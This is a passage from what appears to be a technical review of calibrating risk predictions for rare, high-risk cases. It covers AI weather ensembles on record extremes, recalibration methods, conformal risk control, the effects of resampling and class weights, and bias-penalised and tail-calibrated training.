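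They also moved the threshold further beyond the record, in steps of the local year-to-year standard deviation. If the AI models had a cap on what they could forecast, their advantage should have disappeared. For heat, it grew to between 55% and 62% at two standard deviations, two days ahead. For cold, it shrank for three of the four models, but most of it remained. For wind, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record, by 16% to 19% two days ahead, but two of them fell behind it at the most extreme threshold ten days ahead. The fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was worse than the physics-based ensemble for wind throughout.

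The growing advantage for heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time in ERA5 exceeded the record by two standard deviations, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred, so much of the AI models' gain came from avoiding false alarms. Even at the record itself, about 99% of the improvement by WeatherNext 2, Google's operational AI ensemble, came from days without a record. On days when records fell, its CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, though this comparison is also subject to the dilemma. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, the other three AI ensembles were generally worse than the physics-based one at the heat record and better only beyond it.

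Wessel and colleagues ran a similar test on a finer grid, also for 2022, with two operational AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational GenCast). Measured against HRES-fc0, their Brier scores for record heat three days ahead were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The occurrence ratio was about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and about 0.95 for WeatherGen, so both predicted records slightly more often than they happened. This is the most direct evidence against a cap, because a model that couldn't go beyond past values would predict far too few records. The physics-based ensemble did predict too few, with a ratio of 1.48. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite at two standard deviations beyond the record, possibly because they used a different reference or looked much further into the tail.

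The number of missed records is a poor measure on its own, as a simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble shows. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the raw ensemble. The correction cut this to between 9% and 16%, about as low as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected version predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's.

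The ranking again depended on the reference dataset. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles had worse Brier scores than the physics-based one for heat records at midnight UTC, but better scores at noon. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, scored better than the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 and worse against HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles' Brier scores for station records were 7% to 10% better three days ahead, and 16% to 19% better twelve hours later. The station measurements aren't fully independent, since both reference datasets use them, but neither AI model had trained on them directly.

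These temperature results contradict the claim that AI models in general can't forecast beyond local records. They don't show that the models can handle weather unlike anything they have seen, because the models learned from the whole globe and a record for one place may be ordinary in another. Both studies cover a single year. The evidence on wind is mixed, and Wessel and colleagues leave open how AI models would do on rarer events such as tropical cyclones and extreme rain. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and Engelke, who led the original study, are now testing probabilistic AI models themselves and expect to find similar limits.

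## Recalibrating high predicted risks

The easiest way to repair a model with wrong probabilities is to change only its output. Recalibration does this with a function $g$ that turns each prediction $p$ into a corrected one, $g(p)$. The analyst fits $g$ to cases with known outcomes that were not used to build the model. A more flexible $g$ can correct more kinds of error but needs more cases to fit, and most samples contain few high-risk cases.

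### Intercept update

The simplest correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction:

$$\operatorname{logit} g(p) = a + \operatorname{logit}(p).$$

The analyst chooses $a$ so that the predicted number of events equals the observed number. This adjustment is correct when the odds of the outcome have changed by the same factor for everyone. In the earlier example where the odds doubled, adding 0.69 to the log-odds raises Model A's 45% prediction to 62%, the new true risk, and its 1.6% prediction to 3.2%.

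Estimating the single number $a$ takes few cases. A random sample of 1,000 from that population has about 38 events and only about ten cases with the warning sign, yet it estimates $a$ to within about 0.34, which puts the corrected top prediction between 54% and 70%. The ten high-risk cases alone would leave a margin of 30 percentage points either way. The extra precision comes from the 990 low-risk cases, so it is valid only if the model's error is the same for both groups on the log-odds scale. Model B's error differs between the groups. Because Model B already predicts the right total number of events, the best $a$ is zero, which leaves its 25% prediction unchanged.

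### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, adds a slope:

$$\operatorname{logit} g(p) = a + b \operatorname{logit}(p).$$

The analyst fits $a$ and $b$ with the same regression that gives the calibration slope. With plenty of data, the estimates for Model B are $a = 1.28$ and $b = 1.35$. A predicted risk of 25% has log-odds of −1.10, so the corrected log-odds are $1.28 - 1.35 \times 1.10 \approx -0.20$, a risk of 45%. The same formula lowers 1.808% to 1.606%, so the corrected Model B gives the same predictions as Model A.

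The slope is harder to estimate than the intercept because its precision depends on how widely the predictions vary, as well as on the number of cases. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) reports an example from engineering, where labelled cases are expensive. In one of its datasets, 24 battery cells carried less than a tenth as much information about the slope as 17 cells in another. In its simulations, logistic recalibration on three cells gave a mean log loss (a proper score, lower is better) of 3.43, compared with 0.61 for an intercept update and 0.62 for no correction. Even with 25 cells, the intercept update still had a lower loss than logistic recalibration, at 0.48 against 0.55.

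Having few high-risk cases causes a similar problem for Model B. It makes only two predictions, so the fitted line passes exactly through both observed frequencies. In a random sample of 500, about five cases have the sign, and the corrected prediction is the share of those five that had the outcome, such as 0%, 20% or 40%. In 39% of such samples, the corrected prediction is further from 45% than the original 25% was. With 50 high-risk cases, this happens less than 1% of the time. The analyst can reach 50 much sooner by collecting outcomes mainly for cases with high predictions and weighting them, as described earlier.

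Most models make many different predictions, so the fitted line depends mainly on the range where most predictions fall and is extended from there to the highest risks. This makes the correction more stable, but it is wrong if the error has a different shape at the highest risks. The three-group model described earlier predicted 40% where 50% had the outcome, but because its calibration intercept was 0 and its slope was 1, logistic recalibration leaves it unchanged, however large the sample.

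### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling keeps the slope and drops the intercept. It divides the log-odds of every prediction by a number $T$, the temperature:

$$\operatorname{logit} g(p) = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks that classify images, and its single parameter is easy to estimate from a small sample. It is a poor choice for rare harms because it leaves predictions of 50% unchanged, rather than predictions at the event rate. All of Model B's predictions are below 50%, so a temperature can only raise them all or lower them all, but the high ones need raising and the low ones need lowering. The temperature that minimises log loss is about 0.98, because the 99,000 low-risk cases dominate the fit. It lowers the top group's prediction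 from 25% to 24.6% instead of raising it.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, which an earlier section used to draw calibration curves, can also correct predictions. It replaces each prediction with the height of the step that prediction falls on. It can correct errors of any shape as long as the model ranks cases correctly. With enough data, it also brings Model B to 45%.

Isotonic regression is least reliable at the highest predicted risks, which matter most for screening. If every calibration case in the top step happens to have had the outcome, all future cases with equally high predictions will get a risk of 100%. Each step also gives the same risk to cases whose original predictions differed, which loses some of the model's ranking.

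*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a model with a dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, three smooth methods did best on average: logistic recalibration, beta calibration and quadratic scaling. The last two add a third parameter to the logistic formula, which lets the line bend. Isotonic regression and methods that sort predictions into groups often lowered the ECE but worsened the Brier score. A variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than the standard version.

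Most risk prediction uses older kinds of model on tabular data, and recalibration hardly helped these. In a typical experiment, the best method beat about 60% of its competitors, compared with about 50% for making no correction. The gains were much larger for image classifiers, although only 13 of those experiments had yes-or-no outcomes. Berta and colleagues also found that a common software version of Platt scaling, which applies the formula to the probability itself instead of its log-odds, tended to make the older tabular models worse. Their ranking uses the Brier score over all cases, so a method could rank well and still do poorly on the top 1%.

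### Corrections focused on the threshold

A third parameter would fix the three-group model, because the curve could then pass through all three points and raise the 40% prediction to 50%. Another option is to keep two parameters and fit them near the decision threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proposes two ways to do this.

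Weighted logistic recalibration gives a case less weight the further the observed frequency at its prediction is from the action threshold. Constrained logistic recalibration first estimates the highest net benefit any recalibration could achieve at the threshold, then selects the best-fitting intercept and slope among those whose net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum. Both methods give worse calibration away from the threshold, which is a problem for a programme with several thresholds.

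Mishra and colleagues simulated a model that underestimated risks near a threshold of 30% and overestimated them elsewhere. They report net benefit divided by the event rate, so that a perfect model scores 1. The original model scored 0.430. With 5,000 cases, ordinary logistic recalibration raised this only to 0.455 and still underestimated the risk at the threshold, while the weighted and constrained versions reached 0.503 and 0.504. With 500 cases, most of this advantage disappeared, and the ordinary, weighted and constrained versions scored 0.446, 0.446 and 0.458.

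The evidence for weighted recalibration is weaker on real data. Among 4,830 participants in an American heart study, ordinary logistic recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score already came close to the maximum net benefit. For the 538 Black men in the study, the score predicted an average risk of 12.5%, while 7.1% had an event. Their estimated net benefit was 0.179 with ordinary recalibration and 0.304 with weighted recalibration, but the confidence interval for the second estimate ran from 0.023 to 0.586.

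### Why no recalibration reaches 60%

Every recalibration method that works changes the predicted risk for Model B's top group to 45%. Setting it to 60% would make the model worse, because recalibration keeps the same prediction for all cases that shared one before, and 300 of the 1,000 cases with the sign have a true risk of only 10%. Predicting 60% for all 1,000 would imply 600 events, but only 450 occur.

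Berta and colleagues point out that recalibration can lose information by merging predictions that used to differ. At best, it removes the mapping error, which accounted for 0.0004 of Model B's Brier score of 0.0185 in the earlier split.

Van Calster and colleagues show the same limit in real patients. Logistic recalibration of ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, improved all the strictly proper scores but did not change the ranking of the women. Sensitivity (the share of cancers above the threshold) rose and specificity (the share of benign tumours below it) fell, because recalibration moved more women over the fixed threshold.

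Mishra and colleagues suggest a plot that shows in advance whether recalibration could help a particular programme. The analyst computes net benefit for every possible cutoff on the original predictions, keeping the weight given to a false alarm fixed. For Model B and a programme with a 30% threshold, any cutoff between 1.8% and 25% gives a net benefit of 214 per 100,000 cases, compared with zero at a cutoff of 30%. For a programme with a 50% threshold, flagging the 1,000 cases would give −100, so the best achievable net benefit is zero and recalibration cannot help.

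### A simulation with known true risks

Ebrahim's simulation, which supplied the earlier figures on held-out calibration, also tested these repairs against true risks. Ebrahim registered the protocol on 8 October 2026, before the main run. The study covered 58 fixed scenarios, 1,000 randomly drawn designs and four real clinical datasets. Ebrahim wanted to test whether tabular foundation models need less data to be well calibrated. These neural networks are pretrained on large numbers of simulated tables. They take a new dataset as a prompt and make predictions without fitting any parameters to it. Ebrahim compared three of them, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with FLIC, a penalised logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few.

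With 200 training patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's predictions were too extreme, with median calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75. TabICLv2's predictions were also too extreme, but less so (0.83 to 0.85). TabPFN-3.5's predictions were slightly too moderate, with median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 across the scenarios with 200 or 500 patients. Mitra-v2's slope was close to 1 in half of those scenarios and unclear in the rest. The pretrained models therefore avoided some of the overfitting that occurs in small samples. In the random designs, each of them had a clearly lower average calibration error than FLIC in 25% to 38% of cases and a higher one in none. Most of these improvements were in small samples with many predictors.

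Ebrahim counted a model as adequate if at least 80% of training samples produced nearly the right average, intercept and slope. At event rates of 3% and 10%, no model met this standard at any sample size up to 3,000.

TabICLv2 was the worst of the three with large samples. This seems to be largely because its developers ship it with a fixed temperature of 0.9, which pushes predictions below 50% towards zero. With 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, its average prediction was about 2.3% to 2.4%. At an event rate of 10%, setting the temperature to 1 raised the share of adequate training samples from 8–13% to 62–71%.

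Ebrahim then recalibrated FLIC and the three pretrained models on 100 or 500 new patients from the same population. The error in the table is the ICI, here computed from true risks.

| Situation | Patients used to recalibrate | Effect on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 training patients, 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5 | 100, logistic | Rose from 0.0153 to 0.0346 |
| 500 training patients | 500, intercept or logistic | Unchanged or slightly lower |
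| 200 training patients, 3% event rate, FLIC | 500 | Fell from 0.0190 to 0.0084 |
| 3,000 training patients, FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 500, logistic | Rose by 0.004 to 0.011 |

At an event rate of 10%, 100 patients include about ten events, and a slope estimated from ten events is mostly noise. When the model was trained on 500 patients and recalibrated on only 100, every method made calibration worse, including the intercept update. Isotonic regression was the worst method with either 100 or 500 recalibration patients. Analysts are most likely to overlook the last row, where a model trained on 3,000 patients from the right population has a small error and a correction estimated from 500 adds more error than it removes.

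Recalibration was most useful when the population changed. In the stroke dataset, 80% of patients died or became dependent in one population and 55% in the other. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients cut the average error from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. In the sepsis data described earlier, recalibration cut the average error from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. A calibration test still found errors in 37% to 100% of the recalibrated samples, depending on the outcome. Ebrahim labels the results on real data exploratory because of departures from the protocol.

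Ebrahim advises recalibrating with the logistic method on at least 500 local patients when the training sample is small or the population differs, and not recalibrating when a large training sample comes from the same population. But 500 patients may not be enough for the highest predicted risks. The ICI averages error over all patients, and 500 random cases from the example population include only five with the sign.

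Logistic recalibration improved calibration in two studies of real models. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a large New York health system, it worked better than an intercept update, both overall and in subgroups. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* examines a model from Malawi that underestimated the odds of death by a factor of about 2.2. Logistic recalibration reduced the calibration intercept from 0.81 to 0.04 on the data used for the update. On separate test data the intercept was 0.13, so the predicted odds were still about 12% too low. A correction usually looks better on the cases used to fit it, so the analyst needs to check it on separate cases.

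### Recalibrating before knowing the cause

The 2019 opinion article *Calibration* recommends that analysts consider updating a model when it is poorly calibrated in a new setting. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to reflexive recalibration, which they define as any mathematical adjustment made in response to miscalibration without considering its cause.

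The main example is a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A developed it, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The miscalibration arises because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. If Hospital B's approach is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original in most other hospitals. If both approaches are common, each hospital should use the version that matches its own approach. If Hospital B is about to switch to Hospital A's approach, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at Hospital B. The validation data look the same in all three situations, so no statistic computed from them can determine which model to use.

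Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that "local" recalibration is a workable goal. Nobody has defined how large a locality is, and about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Knowing the cause of miscalibration can make local data unnecessary. For example, family history was a stronger predictor in a prostate cancer model based on clinical records than in one based on a screening trial, because doctors tend to record only striking family histories, whereas everyone in the trial was asked about theirs. Knowing this, users in any hospital can choose the model that suits their kind of records.

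The argument is strongest when recalibration would do harm, as in the earlier example where updating Model A on a successful programme's results switched the programme off. It is weaker as a practical instruction because causes are hard to establish. In most of the published examples that Swaminathan and colleagues collect, the explanation is plausible but untested, and they list three possible causes for one prostate cancer model's underestimates. They accept that the data and expertise for a full investigation may be missing, and they don't oppose recalibration once someone has looked for a cause. Mishra and colleagues, who design recalibration methods, also say that recalibration should not be automatic.

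Statistical tests can at least narrow the choice of repair. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) divides a model's misfit into parts that need different repairs. Logistic recalibration corrects a wrong overall level or spread, while a bend in the calibration curve needs a more flexible correction. Misfit among cases that share a prediction but differ in some recorded feature requires retraining or more information. For Model A, the test could detect this last kind of misfit only if the records contained something that distinguishes the 60% cases from the 10% cases.

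### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A programme can also leave the probabilities uncorrected and change the cutoff instead. Model B with a cutoff of 20% selects the same 1,000 cases as Model A with a cutoff of 30%. Two methods choose the cutoff from labelled cases and guarantee a limit on errors, even if the model is badly calibrated.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs a loss between 0 and some maximum $B$, and a setting $\lambda$ that makes decisions more cautious as it rises, so that the loss never increases. For screening, $\lambda$ can be 1 minus the threshold, and the loss can be 1 if the programme leaves a case alone and the harm happens, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled cases and an average loss of $\hat R(\lambda)$ among them, the method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

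$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable average loss. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. It holds for any model and any sample size, provided that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A change in the population breaks this condition.

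Suppose a programme using Model B accepts missed events in up to 1.8% of all cases. In a typical sample of 10,000, acting on no one misses 204 events, a corrected rate of $(204+1)/10{,}001$, or 2.05%, which is above the limit. Acting on cases with the sign misses 159, a corrected rate of 1.6%, so the method sets the cutoff just below 25%. It finds this useful cutoff even though the predicted 25% should have been 45%.

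The expectation in this guarantee is an average over possible labelled samples as well as over new cases, so an unlucky sample can produce a cutoff that misses too much. Learn-then-Test limits the chance of that. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, apply it to the event rate among the cases that a system leaves alone. The procedure is as follows:

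1. Before looking at the labelled cases, fix a list of cutoffs and the order in which to test them, starting with the most cautious.
2. For each cutoff, count the $N$ cases below it and the $K$ events among them.
3. Compute the probability of seeing $K$ or fewer events if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$, which is $\sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$.
4. If this probability is at most $\delta$, accept the cutoff and go on to the next. Otherwise stop.
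5. Use the highest accepted cutoff. If there is none, act on everybody.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labelled sample, the procedure does not choose a cutoff whose true event rate exceeds $\alpha$. This guarantee requires independent labelled cases from the population that the programme will screen. For Model B, the event rate among cases without the sign is 1.6%. With $\alpha = 2\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, a typical sample of 10,000 is enough to certify the cutoff, but a typical sample of 1,000 is not, because 16 events among 990 cases would be quite likely even at a true rate of 2%.

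If a model were perfectly calibrated, the event rate among cases with predictions below 2% would be at most 2%, and no further adjustment would be needed. Messoudi and Mansar tested the shortcut of relying on calibration in models that return a score between 0 and 1 for decisions such as whether to block a message. Simple ways of choosing the cutoff exceeded the allowed error rate in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn-then-Test with $\delta = 10\%$. The harmful or important class made up 44% to 67% of their test cases, so the study offers no evidence about rare events.

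### Guarantees for high-risk groups

Both guarantees concern an average, and in screening the average is mostly low-risk cases. The programme that keeps missed events below 1.8% of all cases does so with these rates:

| True risk | Chance that a case has the outcome and the programme missed it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 18% |
| All cases | 1.6% |

The rate for the most dangerous cases is ten times the limit, and the guarantee still holds. A stricter target doesn't solve this. To miss at most 10% of events, the programme would have to act on nearly everybody, because 78% of events happen to cases without the sign.

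Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, describe the same problem in software that outlines bowel polyps on medical images. Conformal risk control with one setting for all images kept the average share of missed polyp area near the target, but the share was far above it on the hardest images. Their method first uses separate data to estimate how each case's expected loss depends on the setting. It then chooses a setting for each case so that every case has the same estimated loss, and applies conformal risk control to that common level. The overall guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor. In all three simulated and five real applications, the method had the lowest average loss in the worst-off group.

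However, the improvement for groups depends on the estimates and is not guaranteed without them. Earlier theorems show that, without assumptions about the data, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee correct coverage for every individual case unless its predictions are too broad to be useful. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, found that the best way to estimate each case's expected loss in a classification task was to start from accurate probabilities, which a programme with Model B lacks.

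A firmer option is to run either procedure separately in each group that matters, such as patients over 80. This requires more labelled cases. With a limit of 2% and $\delta = 10\%$, Learn-then-Test needs at least 114 unflagged cases in a group even if none of them has the outcome. The group must also be identifiable in advance. The programme cannot distinguish the 300 cases with a true risk of 60% and no warning sign from 98,700 others, so they cannot have a separate guarantee until someone records a feature that sets them apart.

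## Training and collecting data for the highest-risk cases

Recalibration changes the output of a finished model. If a model underestimates the highest risks because of its training or inputs, analysts have to change those. Several training methods give more emphasis to rare or extreme cases, and usually less to ordinary ones. But no training method can identify dangerous cases whose inputs resemble those of ordinary cases, because that requires new information.

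### Oversampling and class weights

When a harm is rare, many analysts balance the training data so that events and non-events are equally common. Random oversampling duplicates events, and random undersampling discards non-events. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial events by interpolating between a real event and its nearest neighbours among the other events. Class weights leave the data alone and count each event $w$ times in the quantity that training minimises:

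$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,w\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr].$$

If events have weight $w$ in training, the best prediction for a case with true risk $q$ is $wq/(wq+1-q)$, which multiplies the odds by $w$. This is the same formula as when events count extra in the Brier score. Balancing the example population requires $w = 97{,}960/2{,}040 \approx 48$. With this weight, Model A would predict 97.5% for cases with the warning sign and 43.9% for everybody else. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the expected Brier score rises from 0.018 to 0.198. A programme with a 30% threshold would act on all 100,000 cases.

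Balancing can look successful because analysts often classify cases with a default cutoff of 50%. On a balanced model, that cutoff corresponds to a true risk of $1/(1+w)$, here 2.04%, so using it in effect treats a miss as 48 times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst who accepts that ratio can apply the 2.04% threshold to the original model. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested this with logistic regression in simulations and on ovarian cancer data. Models trained on resampled data strongly overestimated risk and had no better AUROC, and moving the threshold on the original model gave a similar balance between sensitivity and specificity.

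Other kinds of model give the same result. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, studied ten clinical problems with data from 605,842 patients, and invited the original developers of several models to retrain them with only the class balance changed. All three resampling methods lowered the AUROC slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. This increase in error is easy to overlook. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of that resampling method, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a measure of calibration.

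A simple correction for class weights and random resampling is to divide the predicted odds by $w$. This returns Model A's predictions to 45% and 1.606%, but it can't bring back discarded data. Undersampling the example population keeps about 11 of the 550 non-events with the sign, so the corrected top prediction has a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 60%, compared with 42% to 48% using all the data.

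In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction on five public datasets and found that it doesn't work for SMOTE. SMOTE adds artificial events between real ones, so it changes what events look like as well as how common they are. Logistic recalibration on held-out data did work, cutting the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021. But Liu set aside 30% of the training data for this, and the AUROC was then 0.848, against 0.850 for a model with no resampling. The procedure therefore did not improve ranking, and recalibrating the original model might have improved its ECE as well. Andersen and colleagues, however, describe earlier simulations in which recalibration could not fully repair the damage.

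Liu found much larger errors with undersampling, which raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 34 events among 2,417 cases. Liu mainly blames the tiny training sets of about 50 cases, because a model trained on another random sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of too little data from the effect of a distorted event rate. The distorted event rate could explain most of the error, since the reweighted Model A has an ECE of 0.42 with no shortage of data.

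When extreme cases are truly scarce, the analyst should collect more of them, selecting them by their inputs. In the earlier population with two warning signs, recruiting extra people with both signs leaves their risk at 60%, so a model with a term for the combination needs no correction. Recruiting extra people because they had the outcome would change that percentage in the data.

### Penalising Type-II bias

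Hydrologists have a method that targets the shortfall on extreme events directly. Conditional-bias-penalised regression adds a second term to the usual squared error, the squared Type-II bias (the average error among cases with the same true value). For a true amount of rain $r$ and a prediction $\hat r$, it minimises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat r - r)^2\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r] - r\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

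where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier set-up, where the prediction is $\lambda$ times a standardised signal that has correlation $\rho$ with the rain, this becomes

$$J = \lambda^2 - 2\lambda\rho + 1 + \alpha(1-\lambda\rho)^2, \quad \text{which is lowest at} \quad \lambda = \frac{(1+\alpha)\rho}{1+\alpha\rho^2}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows from zero, $\lambda$ rises from $\rho$ towards $1/\rho$. The table shows intermediate cases for a correlation of 0.7. An "extreme day" has rain two standard deviations above the average.

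| Penalty $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Mean prediction on extreme days | Squared error, extreme days | Squared error, average days | Squared error, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.43 | 2.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the error on extreme days falls by 29% and the error on average days rises by 80%. The predictions improve only on days more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the average, and get worse on the other 76% of days. A very strong penalty produces larger errors on extreme days than a moderate one, because it amplifies the noise in the signal.

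*Improving Operational Ensemble Streamflow Forecasting with Conditional Bias-Penalized Post-Processing of Precipitation Forecast* tested the method on 20 years of past forecasts for 46 river locations in the United States. Penalised rainfall forecasts generally improved the forecasts of large flows, with bigger gains for larger flows, but made flow forecasts slightly worse on average. Forecasts got much worse at a few locations, including one in California where the rainfall forecasts had very uneven errors. To limit this worsening, the procedure for choosing $\lambda$ focuses on heavier and heavier rain and stops when the average accuracy or the overall bias worsens beyond a set tolerance.

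Jozaghi and colleagues estimated rainfall by combining data from rain gauges, radar and satellites for 21 days in 2015 and 2016. Their penalised method was better than the standard one for hourly amounts above 1 mm. But the penalty also increases errors near the median and produces more negative estimates, which they reset to zero before rescaling the rest.

Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback in two ways. Jozaghi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-model streamflow prediction using conditional bias-penalized multiple linear regression*, average the penalised and ordinary predictions. *Adaptive Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter for Improved Estimation of Extremes* (2022) instead varies $\alpha$ over time, so that the penalty is strong only when conditions seem extreme. It does this in a Kalman filter, a method that updates an estimate as new measurements arrive. In simulations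 with a single variable, the adaptive filter reduced the typical error at the extremes by 20% to 30% and did about as well as the ordinary filter overall. It needs measurements that reveal when the system is in an extreme state, and a patient's file may not contain any.

Some results suggest no trade-off between calibration and error on the highest-risk cases. *An enhanced meteorological ensemble postprocessing scheme* (Zhang, Ghazvinian and Seo, 2022) reports tests on California rainfall in which its forecasts were both better calibrated and less biased on heavy rain than the standard method's. Both can improve only if the standard forecasts were miscalibrated, so part of the gain came from fixing an error that recalibration could also have addressed.

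Results for large events also need careful interpretation because studies usually select these events by what happened, which favors models that exaggerate. The streamflow study states that its score for high flows can be gamed, and it also reports the average over all flows.

### What the penalty does to Model A

The true risks in the example population are known, so the penalty can be applied to Model A. With $\alpha = 1$, the best predictions are 59% for cases with the sign and 1.46% for the rest. This is very close to raising the top prediction from 45% to 60%, the true risk of the most dangerous cases, and leaving the other prediction unchanged. The table shows the effect of this simpler change.

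| | Model A | Top prediction raised to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted events among the 1,000 cases with the sign | 450 | 600 |
| Events that occur among them | 450 | 450 |
| Squared error, cases with a true risk of 60% | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| Squared error, cases with a true risk of 10% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Squared error, all cases | 0.0019 | 0.0021 |
| Net benefit per 100,000 at a 50% threshold | 0 | −100 |

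The top of the error plot improves, but the model's prediction for the flagged group is now 15 points too high. A programme with a 50% threshold would start intervening in these cases and do more harm than good. The model is no better than before at identifying dangerous cases, and the 300 without the sign still have a prediction of 1.606%.

The penalty makes more sense for rainfall estimates that feed a flood model than for a probability that a programme compares with a threshold.

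### Training for tail calibration

Another approach penalises only errors that better use of the model's information could remove. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, minimise the average score plus a penalty for poor tail calibration, meaning extremes that are more frequent or more severe than forecast, or less so:

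$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n S(F_i, y_i) + \gamma \int_0^1 \bigl|\hat Q_t(u) - u\bigr|\,du.$$

Here $S$ is a proper score, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. $\hat Q_t(u)$ is the occurrence ratio above the extreme level $t$, multiplied by the $u$-quantile of the severity values $z_i$. If extremes are as frequent and as severe as forecast, $\hat Q_t(u)$ equals $u$ and the penalty is zero.

The tail penalty is zero for an ideal forecast, one that makes the best use of the available information. The Type-II penalty is not, because even the best available prediction falls short on extreme cases. The tail penalty therefore can't make a good model exaggerate, but it also can't reveal missing information. For a yes-or-no harm, the equivalent would be a penalty on the gap between predicted and observed events in a group the analyst defined in advance. Among cases with the sign, that gap is zero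 for Model A and 200 events for Model B.

Wessel and colleagues also tried a simpler option, adding $\gamma$ times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the ordinary CRPS. With $\gamma = 5$, this counts outcome levels above $t$ six times as much as those below it. They tested both options on three-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. The extreme level was 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. The table compares each option with training on the CRPS alone.

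| Type of model | Added to the CRPS | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Linear | Weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
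| Neural network that generates samples | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
| Neural network that generates samples | Weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The linear model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Even so, the weighted score seems the better choice, because it gave about half the tail error in every model with almost no loss of average accuracy.

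Wessel and colleagues also trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. An analyst who trains one network and checks only the usual scores could therefore miss that it is badly calibrated for extremes. Both additions reduced this variation. They helped most when the original network was badly calibrated in the tail, and could do slight harm when it wasn't.

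These methods matter when a model is too simple to be right for everyone, because they determine which groups have the larger errors. In the population with two signs, the logistic regression without a combined term predicts 46% for people with both signs, whose true risk is 60%. Raising that prediction to 60% also raises the prediction for the 10,000 people with one sign from 7.8% to 9.6%, although their true risk is 5%. Adding the combined term corrects both predictions, so it is better to try this before changing the objective.

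### Conditional value at risk

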